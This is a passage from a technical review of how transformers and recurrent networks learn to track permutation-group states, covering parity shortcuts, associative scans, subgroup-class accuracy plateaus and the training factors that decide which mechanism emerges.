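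In the construction of Liu and colleagues, that step stores the right answer for each possible count, using up to 800 hidden units for parity at length 100. A network that learned this from data would have learned the answer only for counts in its training set. Liu and colleagues tested this on transformers trained to compute parity on strings with, on average, equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, and the errors came at counts that were rare in training. They suggest counting followed by "modulo 2" as one possible explanation, but do not claim to have reverse-engineered the networks.

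The same test would be informative on the parity-associative networks, which were also trained on sequences with equal proportions of odd and even actions. In a random sequence of 100 actions, the number of odd actions falls outside the range 35 to 65 less than once in 500 sequences. Small counts are still common in training because the loss also covers short prefixes, but a count of 80 almost never occurs. A network that memorises the answer for each count should therefore get the parity wrong on sequences made mostly of odd actions, while one that combines the parities of short stretches should be less affected.

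## Recovering the rest of the state after parity

Once a network has the parity of a state, it still has to find the parity complement. Li and colleagues outline a parity-associative scan that builds the complement by joining blocks with an operation called comp. They leave comp "deliberately vague" because different training runs seemed to represent the complement differently. They do describe how the finished states are arranged in the last layers, and some algebra narrows down which rules comp could follow.

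### A triangular prism for S3

Li and colleagues took the vectors from the last or second-to-last layer of parity-associative networks trained on S3 and split them into linear components. The six states sat at the corners of a triangular prism. One axis separated the even states from the odd ones. In the plane at right angles to that axis, the states formed three clusters, each with one even and one odd member. (The paper puts the clusters 60 degrees apart. That is the angle at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Seen from its centre, the corners are 120 degrees apart.)

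A prism makes the correct state easy to read out. If parity and cluster add separately to each state's score, as the patching experiment split by parity suggests, the correct state gets both contributions and every other state gets at most one.

Li and colleagues found the prism in every parity-associative S3 network they examined, but the networks differed in which even state they paired with which odd one. In the pairing the paper works through, the clusters are {123, 213}, {231, 321} and {312, 132}. Swapping the first two digits of a state gives its partner, and both have the same third digit, so the cluster records where object 3 ends up. Li and colleagues suggest that such a network may have learned a particular presentation of S3, a way to generate the whole group from a few elements. Here the generators would be the swap 213 and the rotation 231, and other pairings would correspond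 to other presentations.

The pairings are weak evidence for this idea, because every possible pairing has such a description. Three even states can be matched with three odd ones in only six ways. Three of these group the states that agree on where some object (1, 2 or 3) ends up, and the other three group the states that agree on which object occupies some position. A swap and a rotation would therefore explain the pattern even if the network matched the states at random.

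### A partial picture for S5

For S5, Li and colleagues projected the second-to-last layer of a parity-associative Pythia-160M model onto three directions, one for parity and two at right angles to it. On each side of the parity axis, they found the same four clear clusters, one in the centre and three forming prongs around it. The clusters matched the position of object 1, except that positions 4 and 5 shared a cluster. The paper's phrase is "the position of 1 in the state", which could also mean the place of the digit 1 in the string, and so which object ends up first. The classes would be the same sizes under either reading. Many different states overlapped in the plot, so these three directions do not identify the state as they do in S3.

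The position of object 1 divides the 120 states into five classes of 24, and parity halves each class. Even a plot that separated all five positions would therefore leave 12 candidate states, or 3.58 of the original 6.91 bits of uncertainty.

The merged cluster may be an effect of the projection. Five points that are all the same distance apart need four dimensions. A two-dimensional projection can put positions 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a triangle and positions 4 and 5 together at its centre, which would produce three prongs and a central cluster. The difference between positions 4 and 5 would then lie in a direction the plot leaves out. This explanation requires the merged cluster to be the central one. Training a linear probe to read object 1's position from the full vector would test this explanation.

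The S3 prism suggests what a complete complement could look like in S5. In S3, knowing where one object ends up leaves two states of opposite parity. In S5, knowing where three objects end up does the same, because the last two can go in either order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to place three objects, which is the number of values the complement must take. Clusters for object 1 would then be one part of the complement, and the places of two more objects would supply the rest. Li and colleagues report clusters for only one object.

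### Joining two blocks in S3

Coordinates for the elements of S3 help explain how the scan builds the clusters at the end of the network, since the clusters alone do not show this. Let f be the swap 213 and r the rotation 231. Every element of S3 can be written as f^e r^c, meaning e swaps followed by c rotations, where e is 0 or 1 and c is 0, 1 or 2.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
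| e = 0 (even) | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| e = 1 (odd) | 213 | 321 | 132 |

The rows are the two parities and the columns are the three clusters in the pairing above, so the number c is one possible parity complement.

Moving the swap to the front reverses every rotation it passes, as with the flips and turns of a triangle, so r^c f = f r^(−c). For example, 231 followed by 213 gives 132, and so does 213 followed by 312.

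Now take a left block f^(e₁) r^(c₁) and a right block f^(e₂) r^(c₂). Moving the right block's swap to the front gives

f^(e₁) r^(c₁) f^(e₂) r^(c₂) = f^(e₁+e₂) r^((−1)^(e₂) c₁ + c₂).

The parities add, as they always do, and the complements join by the rule

c = (−1)^(e of the right block) × c of the left block + c of the right block (mod 3).

If the right block is even, the two values of c add. If it is odd, the left value changes sign first. The parity of the left block does not affect the result.

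The register ε that Li and colleagues describe holds the parity of the running state, but the rule needs the parity of a block. When position t fetches from an earlier position u, the state s_t is s_u followed by the right block, so the right block's parity is the difference between the parities of s_t and s_u, modulo 2. Position t already holds the parity of s_t and gets the parity of s_u from the fetched vector, so it can compute this difference.

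The sign matters in a layer 2 join in the eight-action example. Position 5 holds the block 213 (c = 0) and fetches the block 321 (c = 1) from position 3. The running state is even at position 3 and odd at position 5, so the right block, 213, is odd. The rule therefore gives c = −1 + 0 = 2 modulo 3. Both blocks are odd, so the joined block is even. The even permutation with c = 2 is 312, which agrees with direct multiplication.

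A feed-forward step that followed this rule would handle 18 cases (three left values × three right values × two parities), half as many as the 36 pairs of whole permutations.

### Why the complement cannot be scanned alone

This rule needs the parity bit. The permutations 123 and 213 both have c = 0. But 231 followed by 123 is 231, with c = 1, while 231 followed by 213 is 132, with c = 2. No rule that receives only the two values of c can give both answers.

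Zhang and Li prove a general version. Suppose a summary s assigns a value to every element of a group G, and that an operation M can always compute the summary of a product from the summaries of its two factors:

s(gh) = M(s(g), s(h)) for all g and h in G.

A scan needs this property because it joins blocks it has already summarised. Let N be the set of elements with the same summary as the identity e, the permutation that moves nothing. Then N must be a normal subgroup, and s must label its cosets. The proof takes four steps.

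1. N is closed under products. If n and m are in N, then s(nm) = M(s(n), s(m)) = M(s(e), s(e)) = s(e).
2. N contains the inverse of each of its elements. If n is in N, then s(n⁻¹) = M(s(n⁻¹), s(e)) = M(s(n⁻¹), s(n)) = s(e). So N is a subgroup.
3. N is normal. For any g in the group, s(g n g⁻¹) is what M gives for the summaries of g, n and g⁻¹ in turn. Replacing s(n) by s(e) changes nothing, so the result is s(g g⁻¹) = s(e), and g n g⁻¹ is also in N.
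4. Two elements share a summary exactly when they share a coset of N. If h = gn with n in N, then s(h) = M(s(g), s(e)) = s(g). Conversely, if s(h) = s(g), then s(g⁻¹h) = M(s(g⁻¹), s(g)) = s(e), so g⁻¹h is in N.

S3 has three normal subgroups: the identity alone, the three rotations, and the whole group. A summary that composes over arbitrary blocks of S3 therefore records the full permutation, its parity, or nothing. The same holds in S5, where A5 takes the place of the rotations.

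This rules out scanning any parity complement by itself, whichever pairing a training run produces. A complement that pairs each even state with one odd state gives the identity exactly one partner, so N would have two elements, and neither S3 nor S5 has a normal subgroup of that size. In the pairing above, N would be {123, 213}, but composing 231, 213 and 312 (the inverse of 231) in that order gives 321, which is not in N.

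Reading the sequence one action at a time allows more kinds of summary than a scan does, because the summary only has to be updated when the next action is known in full. Zhang and Li show that the classes can then be the right cosets of any subgroup H, normal or not, where a right coset is the set of all products hq for one state q, with h ranging over H. The clusters of c are right cosets of {123, 213}. The joining rule confirms that they can be updated this way, since the right block is then a single visible action, whose parity is known. A person can follow only object 3 through a series of shuffles in the same way, but a scan cannot.

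The theorem covers only summaries that depend on nothing but the block's own product. The running parity at position t depends on every action since the start, so the theorem does not apply to it. This is why the parity-associative scan can keep parity and complement in separate registers and still combine them. Zhang and Li caution that their result classifies exact summaries and does not show that a trained network stores one.

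### S3 needs no scan once parity is known

The fixed-depth method for S3, which counts flips and then adds up signed turns, follows from the same joining rule. Write each action as a_i = f^(e_i) r^(b_i) and each state as s_t = f^(ε_t) r^(c_t), so that ε_t is the running parity. Adding one action to the state is a join whose right block is a_t:

c_t = (−1)^(e_t) c_(t−1) + b_t (mod 3).

Multiply both sides by (−1)^(ε_t). Because ε_t = ε_(t−1) + e_t, the two factors of (−1)^(e_t) cancel, leaving

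(−1)^(ε_t) c_t = (−1)^(ε_(t−1)) c_(t−1) + (−1)^(ε_t) b_t (mod 3).

The quantity on the left is now a plain running total, to which each action adds a signed number. Summing from the start and undoing the sign gives

c_t = (−1)^(ε_t) × Σ (−1)^(ε_i) b_i (mod 3), summed over i = 0 to t.

For the eight actions used before, the calculation goes as follows.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
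| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 213 | 231 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 |
| Rotations in the action, b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Running parity, ε | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed value | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Complement, c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| State | 213 | 321 | 132 | 123 | 231 | 213 | 123 | 312 |

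The last position has c = 2 and even parity, so the state is 312, and the other seven states are also correct.

After the parity stage, each position can compute its signed value locally. One attention head can then add the signed values, and a feed-forward step can reduce the total modulo 3 and fix the sign. This is a small case of the construction that Liu and colleagues use for all solvable semiautomata. They break a semiautomaton into counters and memory units, each of which one transformer layer can simulate, and arrange them in a cascade so that later units can use the states of earlier ones. For S3, the cascade is a counter modulo 2 whose value sets the direction of a counter modulo 3.

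The trained networks don't seem to use this formula. In prefix patching with a same-parity pair, the running parities stay the same, so only the first term of the sum changes. A network using the formula would keep this difference at position 0 until the summing layer, then move it to every later position at once. The patching map would show a sharp L, but Li and colleagues found the exponential curve of a scan. Their probes by sequence length are also evidence against the formula, which would make the states at all lengths readable at the same layer.

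The reason training produces a scan here is unknown. The difficulty of counting cannot fully explain this, because the same networks do a similar task when they turn a count of odd actions into a parity.

Diagonal state-space models, which are recurrent networks that update each number in their memory separately, can also miss this solution. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) built the same two-counter cascade by hand in a two-layer model of this type, and it tracks S3 at any length. They then trained several two-layer models of the same type on sequences of up to 60 actions, starting from length 2, and tested them on longer ones. None reached 90% accuracy on S3 at length 100 or beyond, although an ordinary recurrent network did so at length 1,000. A model that started training close to the hand-built solution learned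 the task and extended it to sequences at least four times longer than those in training. The obstacle was therefore in training, since the model could represent the solution. This test is stricter than scoring transformers at the training length, so the comparison supports only the general point that a short solution can exist without gradient descent finding it.

### What remains in S5

The same trick works in S5 up to the last step. Let f now be 21345, the swap of the first two positions, and insert copies of f between the actions wherever the running parity is odd. That is, replace each action by

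m_i = f^(ε_(i−1)) a_i f^(ε_i),

with ε_(−1) = 0. Each m_i is even, because the swaps added on either side make up for any odd action. In the product m_0 m_1 ... m_t, the neighbouring copies of f cancel in pairs, since swapping twice does nothing. What is left is the original product with one possible swap at the end:

m_0 m_1 ... m_t = s_t f^(ε_t).

The network can therefore multiply the m_i and, if the final parity is odd, apply f once more to get the state. For example, suppose the actions are 42315 followed by 12534. The first is odd and the second even, so the running parity is odd at both positions. The converted actions are 41325 and 12534 (the second does not change). Their product is 31524, and exchanging the digits 1 and 2 gives 32514, the correct state. Shakerinava and colleagues give a general method for any normal subgroup, in which a first layer tracks the quotient, converts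 the inputs to elements of the subgroup, and passes them to the layers above.

Each position can convert its own action as soon as it knows its running parity. In S3 the converted actions are rotations, which commute, so adding them up is enough. In S5 they are elements of A5, where order matters. If the original actions are independent and uniformly random over S5, the converted ones are independent and uniformly random over A5, regardless of the parities. So after the parity stage, a network trained on S5 still has to multiply a hundred random even permutations, and the parities give it no further help.

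This problem has no known shortcut, because A5, like S5, is not solvable. A network also cannot separate out a second property as it did parity, because A5 has no normal subgroups other than the identity and itself. By the theorem above, a summary of A5 that composes over arbitrary blocks therefore either determines the whole permutation or is constant. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a k-layer diagonal state-space model at finite precision can track a group if and only if the group can be reduced to the identity in k steps, each passing to a normal subgroup with a commutative quotient. S3 takes two steps, but A5 cannot take even one, so no number of layers is enough for it.

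Parity makes each join in S5 smaller but does not reduce the number of joins. The table shows how many cases a feed-forward step would have to handle with a complete lookup table.

| What the blocks hold | Cases in S3 | Cases in S5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole permutations | 36 | 14,400 |
| Complements, plus the right block's parity | 18 | 7,200 |
| Products of converted actions | 9 | 3,600 |

A pairwise scan over 100 actions takes seven joins in every row. Converting the actions also takes layers, because no position can start until its parity is ready. If the parity stage ends between layers 3 and 5, a twelve-layer network has seven to nine layers left, which is just enough for seven joins in GPT-2. The parity stage leaves Pythia even further short of the layers it would need for a strictly pairwise scan.

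The patching maps suggest that the trained networks start scanning for the rest of the state before the parity stage ends. On same-parity pairs, Li and colleagues describe the same exponential pattern in both kinds of network, whereas a scan that began after the parity stage would stay flat for the first few layers and then rise. The comparison is by eye, so a short delay could have been missed. If the network joins blocks before the running parity is available, it must get the right block's parity from somewhere else, most simply from the block itself. The blocks would then hold whole permutations, as they do in the associative scan, and the network would compute parity twice. Since the output follows the early parity when the two disagree, the last layers would have to take the complement from the scan and the parity from the earlier stage.

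Probing a position in the middle of the sequence could distinguish these possibilities. If blocks hold whole permutations, the vector at position 50 should contain the parity of its own block, though perhaps not in a linearly readable form. If blocks hold only complements, the vector contains the parity of the whole running state, and the block's parity appears only when position 50 receives another position's running parity.

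Li and colleagues suspect that the networks compute the complement by a brittle method, perhaps partly through memorisation. Memorising the joins would be harmless on S3, because the complete table has at most 36 entries and each appears many times in a million training sequences. Any brittleness there would have to come from another part of the mechanism, such as attention fetching from the wrong position. On S5, a network that had learned only some of the thousands of cases would make an error whenever a join required a case it hadn't learned, and this would be more likely on longer sequences because they need more joins.

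## Where exact tracking stops and what the model still knows

Li and colleagues tested their trained networks on held-out sequences of many lengths. The networks were almost always correct up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 actions of the training sequences, and their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. The researchers define the cutoff length as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%, and measured one cutoff for the exact state and another for its parity.

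In the associative-scan networks, the state and parity cutoffs were equal, as expected if parity becomes available only with the state. In the parity-associative networks, the parity cutoff was longer, so at some sequence lengths the network could still rule out half of the states but could not reliably pick the right one from the rest. The associative-scan networks generally tracked the exact state over longer sequences.

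### Why depth does not explain the cutoff

A network that joins blocks in pairs once per layer could cover 2^12 = 4,096 actions in twelve layers. In Pythia, a strictly pairwise scan could cover only 64 actions, but joining four blocks at a time would raise the limit to 4^6 = 4,096. Depth alone therefore does not explain a cutoff near 100.

The training data are a more likely cause. No training label requires a position to look back more than 99 places, so training does not push the network to learn an eighth pairwise join. But seven joins cover 128 actions, and position 110 needs the same look-back distances as position 90, from 1 to 64 places. A pairwise scan that worked the same way at every position would therefore stay exact up to length 128. A cutoff nearer to 100 would mean that the network's fetches depended on the positions used in training. This is plausible in GPT-2, which learns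 a separate vector for each position and gets no training on this task past the hundredth.

Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 actions of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. After the 25-action stage, all five predicted both parity and state perfectly. After the 50-action stage, the two that went on to learn the associative scan had extended their range, but the three that learned the parity-associative scan had not. A pairwise scan first needs a sixth join at 33 actions, so the scans in those three models could have failed there.

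### The right class, and a guess within it

Zhang and Li (preprint, September 2026) studied what smaller networks predict after exact tracking fails. Their main model is a four-layer transformer of the same family as Pythia, with 256 numbers per position and about 3.2 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on uniformly random sequences of 100 actions, with a label at every position. The standard run had 74,219 updates of 256 sequences each, or about 19 million sequences in total.

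The exact frontier is the longest unbroken run of prefixes on which the model predicts the correct state at least 75% of the time. It was short. On the symmetries of a square, for example, versions of this model with two to six layers had frontiers of 2 to 12 actions. Past the frontier, accuracy settled at a level above chance that depended on the group.

Zhang and Li explain this level by grouping states into classes. In S3, S4 (the 24 permutations of four objects) and S5, the classes are the two parities. The calculation for parity also applies to other classes. A model that always finds the right class but has no further information is right one time in f, where f is the number of states in a class. This prediction has no adjustable parameter. The table compares it with accuracy among answers in the right class, at positions 17 to 100.

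| Group | States | Class size f | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25.00% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.50% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

Two of these groups show that the effect is not limited to parity. A4 contains the 12 even permutations of four objects, which all have the same parity but still fall into three classes. Four objects can be paired off in three ways (12|34, 13|24 and 14|23), and an even permutation either leaves all three pairings in place or cycles them in one of two directions, which gives three classes of four. SL(2,3), a group of 2 × 2 matrices with entries modulo 3, also has three classes, but each has eight members. The model's accuracy on SL(2,3) was half its accuracy on A4, so accuracy depends on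 the size of the classes, not their number.

The control group A5 has no parity and no other quotient, so all its elements form a single class. The networks scored 0.99 to 1.01 times chance on it. In C8, the eight rotations of an octagon, order does not matter and each class has one member. The same architecture reached 99.26% exact accuracy on C8 at the same positions.

An accuracy of one in f could come from spreading probability evenly over the class or from always naming the same member with full confidence, so Zhang and Li examined the output probabilities of one A4 model. It identified the right class 99.96% of the time and placed 0.05% of its probability outside that class. Within the class, its probabilities differed from an even split by 0.00023 bits on average, compared with the 2 bits needed to choose among four members. Linear probes on the internal vectors could identify the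 class but did little better than chance on the state's index within it. The probes could have missed a nonlinear encoding of that index.

The researchers also checked that they had not imposed the classes themselves. For nine groups, they sorted the true states by how similar the model's average outputs were, without specifying any subgroup, and recovered exactly the predicted classes.

The model also made an isolated error near the start of the sequence, unrelated to classes. When a sequence begins by repeating one action, such as 2143 followed by 2143, every position in the repeated stretch has the same vector. This model encodes position only through the distances that attention uses, and an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights. The network must therefore give the same answer at both positions, although the correct answer at the second is 1234. On A4, this lowered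 accuracy at the second position to 92.2%.

### What a model can compute without order

The classes in the table are what a model can still determine when it ignores the order of its inputs. Zhang and Li call such a model order-blind, meaning that its output depends only on how often each action occurs. They put two states in the same class if multiplying by commutators, which are products of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, turns one into the other. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for sequences of at least three actions, an order-blind model can compute a property of the product on every sequence if and only if the property is the same for all states within each class.

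One direction is simple. Multiplication of classes does not depend on order, so the counts of the actions determine the class of the product. For the other direction, take the actions x, y and z, followed by actions that move nothing. Exchanging y and z changes the product, because

xyz = (xzy)(y⁻¹z⁻¹yz),

but an order-blind model must give the same output for both sequences. The last bracket is a commutator, and since x can be any element, xzy can be any state. The property therefore stays the same when any state is multiplied by any such commutator.

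The theorem requires at least three actions. With only two, the products xy and yx always have the same cycle structure, so a model that ignores order can compute the cycle structure too. In the earlier S5 example, 42315 and 12534 give 32514 in one order and 42531 in the other, and both products move four objects in a single cycle.

A model that cannot compute the state on every sequence might still guess well on average, because some collections of actions favour particular products. If all the actions are 123, for instance, the product is certain. Zhang and Li define the best possible accuracy of an order-blind model at length t as

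C_t = E_M [ max over g of Pr(s_t = g | M) ],

where M is the collection of actions without their order, and E_M averages over all such collections. For uniformly random actions from a finite group, they prove that C_t never increases with length and that

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)).

The right-hand side is below 0.9 percentage points at 17 actions and about 0.000015 percentage points at 50.

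Direct calculation gives tighter figures for small groups. In S3, an order-blind model can reach at most 63.4% accuracy for three actions, 38.5% for eight and 33.5% for seventeen. The plateaus in the table are therefore close to these limits.

Zhang and Li shuffled the prefixes in 28 runs on seven groups to test whether the networks ignore order. Beyond the exact frontier, the output probabilities hardly changed. This does not prove that the networks ignore order completely, or explain why training stops there.

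### A finer class, and much longer training

One S4 network, a three-layer GPT-2 model whose inputs were all odd permutations, tracked more than parity. It tracked how the state rearranges the three pairings of the four objects. There are six such rearrangements, which multiply like S3, and each leaves four candidate states. The network identified the right rearrangement almost always up to position 20, and 72% of the time at position 100. When it did, it picked the exact state 25.01% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four candidates.

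Unlike parity, this class depends on the order of the actions, but the restriction to odd inputs probably made it easier to track. Every odd permutation of four objects exchanges two pairings and keeps the third, so it acts as a flip of the triangle. The number of flips therefore equals the number of actions so far. The signs in the previous section's formula for S3 then alternate with position, and a single alternating count modulo 3 gives the class. Of 21 runs on seven groups, five settled on an intermediate class of this kind.

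Longer training on the full set of inputs did not have this effect. Zhang and Li trained one S4 network for five million updates, about 67 times the standard budget. Its exact frontier never passed 10 and ended at 9. At positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, and its exact accuracy given the right parity was 8.28%, close to one in twelve. Its accuracy on the six-way class never exceeded 34.1%, compared with the 33.3% that parity alone allows. Two other runs stopped early, after 2.41 million and 965,000 updates, with conditional accuracies of 9.41% and 8.81%.

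### Gradients that cancel

Every label gives the exact state, so a model can still lower its loss by finding the right member of a class. Zhang and Li tested whether this training signal remains after averaging over sequences. They built sets of input sequences whose final states cover every member of one class, and isolated the part of each training gradient that distinguishes the members. Sequences with different final states push the weights towards predicting different members, and these pushes cancel if the network responds to the sequences in the same way.

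They measured the cancellation by

R = ‖Σ ℓ_i‖ / Σ ‖ℓ_i‖,

where ℓ_i is the part of the gradient that comes from the label of sequence i. R is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. At position 40, it was between 0.8% and 3.3% in nine networks trained on A4, SL(2,3) and S4. In one A4 network, the combined signal, which also includes the model's own departure from an even split, peaked at position 5 and had fallen to 1.63% of that peak by position 40.

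Gradient cancellation could cause the frontier to stall, but it could also result from the stall, since a network that cannot distinguish the members will produce cancelling gradients. Zhang and Li tested this by altering the gradients during training. Neither generic perturbations nor a change aligned with a direction from later training moved the frontier, though the second improved accuracy locally. Zhang and Li therefore leave open whether cancellation causes the stall.

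They also tested whether the theory of Marchetti and colleagues, which predicts the order in which small networks learn representations, could predict how much of the state a transformer resolves. They used S3 × C3, whose elements pair a permutation of three objects with a count modulo 3, and gave the two parts matching scores under the theory. The transformers learned the count accurately but only the parity of the permutation, so the score alone does not determine how much of the state they resolve.

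### Recurrent networks refine further

Zhang and Li trained LSTMs and GRUs, two types of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as the four-layer transformer. All of them eventually solved the task on S4. On S5, three GRUs passed through the same stages.

| States left in the class | What the network can identify | Exact accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Parity | 1.7% |
| 12 | Parity and the place of one object | 8.3% |
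| 3 | Parity and the places of two objects | 33.3% |
| 1 | The state | 100% |

Two of the three reached the last row, and the third stayed at 33%. On A5, the transformers stayed at chance. All six recurrent networks went through a stage where they tracked the places of two objects and then came close to exact tracking, although one later lost it.

The classes in the middle rows are cosets of non-normal subgroups. A model can track such a class one action at a time, but a scan cannot combine them, as the proof about composable summaries showed. Zhang and Li found no such classes in five four-layer transformers on S5, checked every 50 updates. They describe this as an observed contrast, not a limit of the architecture. One S4 transformer did pass through such a stage after they added feedback from the preceding position.

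Recurrence alone does not guarantee refinement. With a higher learning rate, the S5 GRUs continued to track only parity, with exact accuracy of 2% to 4%, and the A5 GRUs stayed below 4%. Mamba-2, a state-space model, often stopped at the same classes as the transformers.

### Four layers against twelve

The two groups of researchers trained transformers on the same task with labels at every position, and got very different results on S5.

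| | Li and colleagues, default | Zhang and Li, main model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per position | 768 | 256 |
| Parameters | about 160 million | about 3.2 million |
| Starting weights | trained on ordinary text | random |
| Training sequences | 900,000, repeated 20 times | about 19 million random draws |
| Result on S5 | exact to nearly 100 actions | short exact prefix, then parity |

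The definitions do not explain the difference, since the 98% cutoff is stricter than the 75% frontier. Depth may contribute, but it is not enough on its own. Zhang and Li trained S5 networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers at the smaller width, using 36 pairs of random seeds at each depth. None learned an associative scan, and all either learned parity first or made no progress.

Depth did help in wider networks on S3. With 768 numbers per position and 10,000 training updates, the median length at which accuracy first fell below 98% was 6.5 for three layers, 9 for four, 15 for seven and 39 for twelve. Extra layers may therefore help only when the network is wide enough, but this comparison also changes the group. Doubling the width of a four-layer network on the symmetries of a square left it at the class level.

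Transformers can learn to track a non-solvable group without pretraining. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on A5 from random weights, and by their fitted line, twelve layers can track about 55 actions. But they used 100 million training sequences, roughly five times as many as Zhang and Li's standard run.

Numerical precision is another possible explanation. Zhang and Li ran the narrow S5 networks partly in a 16-bit format, whereas Li and colleagues mention that format only for models above 700 million parameters. When Zhang and Li reran the released S5 training code in the 16-bit format, the network performed no better than chance, and they excluded the run. Repeating that run at full precision, and then reducing the width step by step, would show whether precision or width matters.

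### One solution for all lengths, or many

A scan should apply the same joins at every position. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) counted training examples to test a related question, whether a network uses one solution for all lengths. If it does, examples of one length should help it learn the others.

For each task, they searched for N*, the smallest number of training sequences with which a network learns the task. At each size they trained 15 networks, one for each combination of three learning rates and five random seeds, and counted the size as sufficient if at least one network succeeded. The transformer was a six-layer GPT-2 model that represented each position with 256 numbers. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

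They then compared the cost of learning lengths 2 to L separately with the cost of learning them all in one network:

κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + ... + N*_L) / N*_joint.

A value well above 1 means the lengths share a solution. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means the lengths interfere with each other.

For addition modulo 5, transformers had values near or below 1 in every training format. The lowest, 0.28, came from transformers that wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the whole input. Recurrent networks had values far above 1 when they received a label at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues report the same pattern for S5, with transformers learning largely separate solutions for each length.

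The result is directly relevant to the scan when every position has a label. A causal network's output at position 10 doesn't depend on whether the sequence continues, so the network can have different solutions for different positions but not for different lengths. If it learns each position separately and later positions need more examples, κ cannot exceed 1, because only the longest sequences provide labels for the last position.

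Suppose a scan with uniform joins needs the same number of sequences, N, to learn each join. Nine separate networks, one for each length from 2 to 10, would need 9N sequences in total. The joint network would need 4.5N, because the fourth join matters only for lengths 9 and 10, which make up two ninths of the mixed data. κ would therefore be about 2. The measured values are lower, which suggests that the transformers reuse less across positions than a uniform scan would.

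However, we can't infer the mechanism from the example counts. For addition modulo 5 with a label at every position, a transformer needed 9,200 sequences when all had length 20, but 2 million when the lengths varied from 2 to 20. Learning each position separately would account for only about 175,000, so something else in the training also made the mixed task harder.

These results also do not contradict the patching maps of Li and colleagues. A network could learn the right look-back distance separately at each position and still produce the patching map of a scan. It would differ from a network that had learned a general scan only at positions absent from training.

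Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their transformers on sequences twice the training length, and the models scored at or near chance on addition. Doubling the length always requires one more round of pairwise joins, so even a perfectly uniform scan would fail that test. Lengths just beyond training are more informative, because a uniform pairwise scan should remain exact up to 32 actions after training on 20, and up to 128 after training on 100.

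## What decides which mechanism a model learns

Networks that learn the associative scan usually track states over longer sequences and reach a lower training loss than networks that learn the parity-associative scan, but many training runs still produce the parity-associative scan. To find out why, Li and colleagues studied the order in which networks learn parity and state, the model and the data, and what a network had learned before training on the task.

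### Parity first, or parity and state together

Li and colleagues followed the training of two Pythia models on S5, one that learned the associative scan and one that learned the parity-associative scan. Both became accurate on short sequences before longer ones. The parity-associative model learned the parity of the state over all 100 positions before it learned to predict the state itself. In the associative-scan model, accuracy on parity and state rose together. Associative-scan models also tended to converge faster.

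The loss function may explain why parity so often comes first. Knowing the parity lowers the loss by about 0.69 at each position whose state the network cannot compute, or by close to 69 over a sequence of 100 actions. To lower the loss as much through exact tracking alone, a network would have to track about 39 more positions in S3, or 14 in S5. Once a network has learned parity, exact tracking also lowers the loss by less at each position, which weakens the training pressure to learn it. If this is right, parity should compete with exact tracking more strongly in S3 than in S5. Li and colleagues found both mechanisms in both groups but give proportions only for S3, so the comparison remains untested.

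A model can learn parity first even without long sequences. The two-layer networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to multiply only two permutations also learned parity early.

In MIT's news article about the study, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), first author Belinda Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation, but they show only that early parity is correlated with the final mechanism. Some of the experiments below test causation better by changing what a network learns first.

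### Sorting runs after 10,000 updates

Because the learning patterns differ so early, Li and colleagues sorted networks in their later experiments without waiting for full probing and patching results. They used each network's accuracy at each sequence length after 10,000 updates, about 7% of a full run. By then a network has seen every training sequence at least once and some twice.

This procedure assumes that a network keeps the mechanism it appears to have at that point. There is some support for this in the runs that trained on gradually longer sequences, where the two kinds of network already behaved differently at 50 actions. Also, a smaller network that Zhang and Li trained for five million updates never learned more than parity beyond the short prefix it tracked exactly.

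The procedure also assumes that accuracy curves identify the mechanism. A gap between parity and state accuracy shows that the network can find the parity of sequences whose states it cannot yet compute, but not how it finds the rest of the state. The GRUs that Zhang and Li trained on S5 also learned parity before the state, even though a GRU reads one action at a time and so has no scan across layers. For transformers, the evidence linking accuracy curves to mechanisms comes from the networks that Li and colleagues also examined with probes and patches. They do not report how many runs they sorted at 10,000 updates and then checked against later patching maps.

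### Data order and model size

Li and colleagues describe the mechanism a model learns as a deterministic function of its architecture, size, starting weights and training data. Any training run that fixes its random choices is deterministic in this sense, so it is more useful to ask which factors change the odds of learning each mechanism.

Li and colleagues tried up to 12 orders of the training data and found that order alone can change which mechanism a model learns. Every network has seen the whole training set by 10,000 updates, so the difference must come from the sequence of updates. Small early differences may plausibly decide whether a network finds the parity before it learns to join longer blocks, and the loss may then favour the mechanism it has started to learn. Nobody has tested this, for example by swapping the first few hundred batches between two runs.

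Twelve runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a model learns each mechanism. If six of twelve runs learn the associative scan, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 21% to 79%. The firmer conclusions come from pooling runs over several model sizes.

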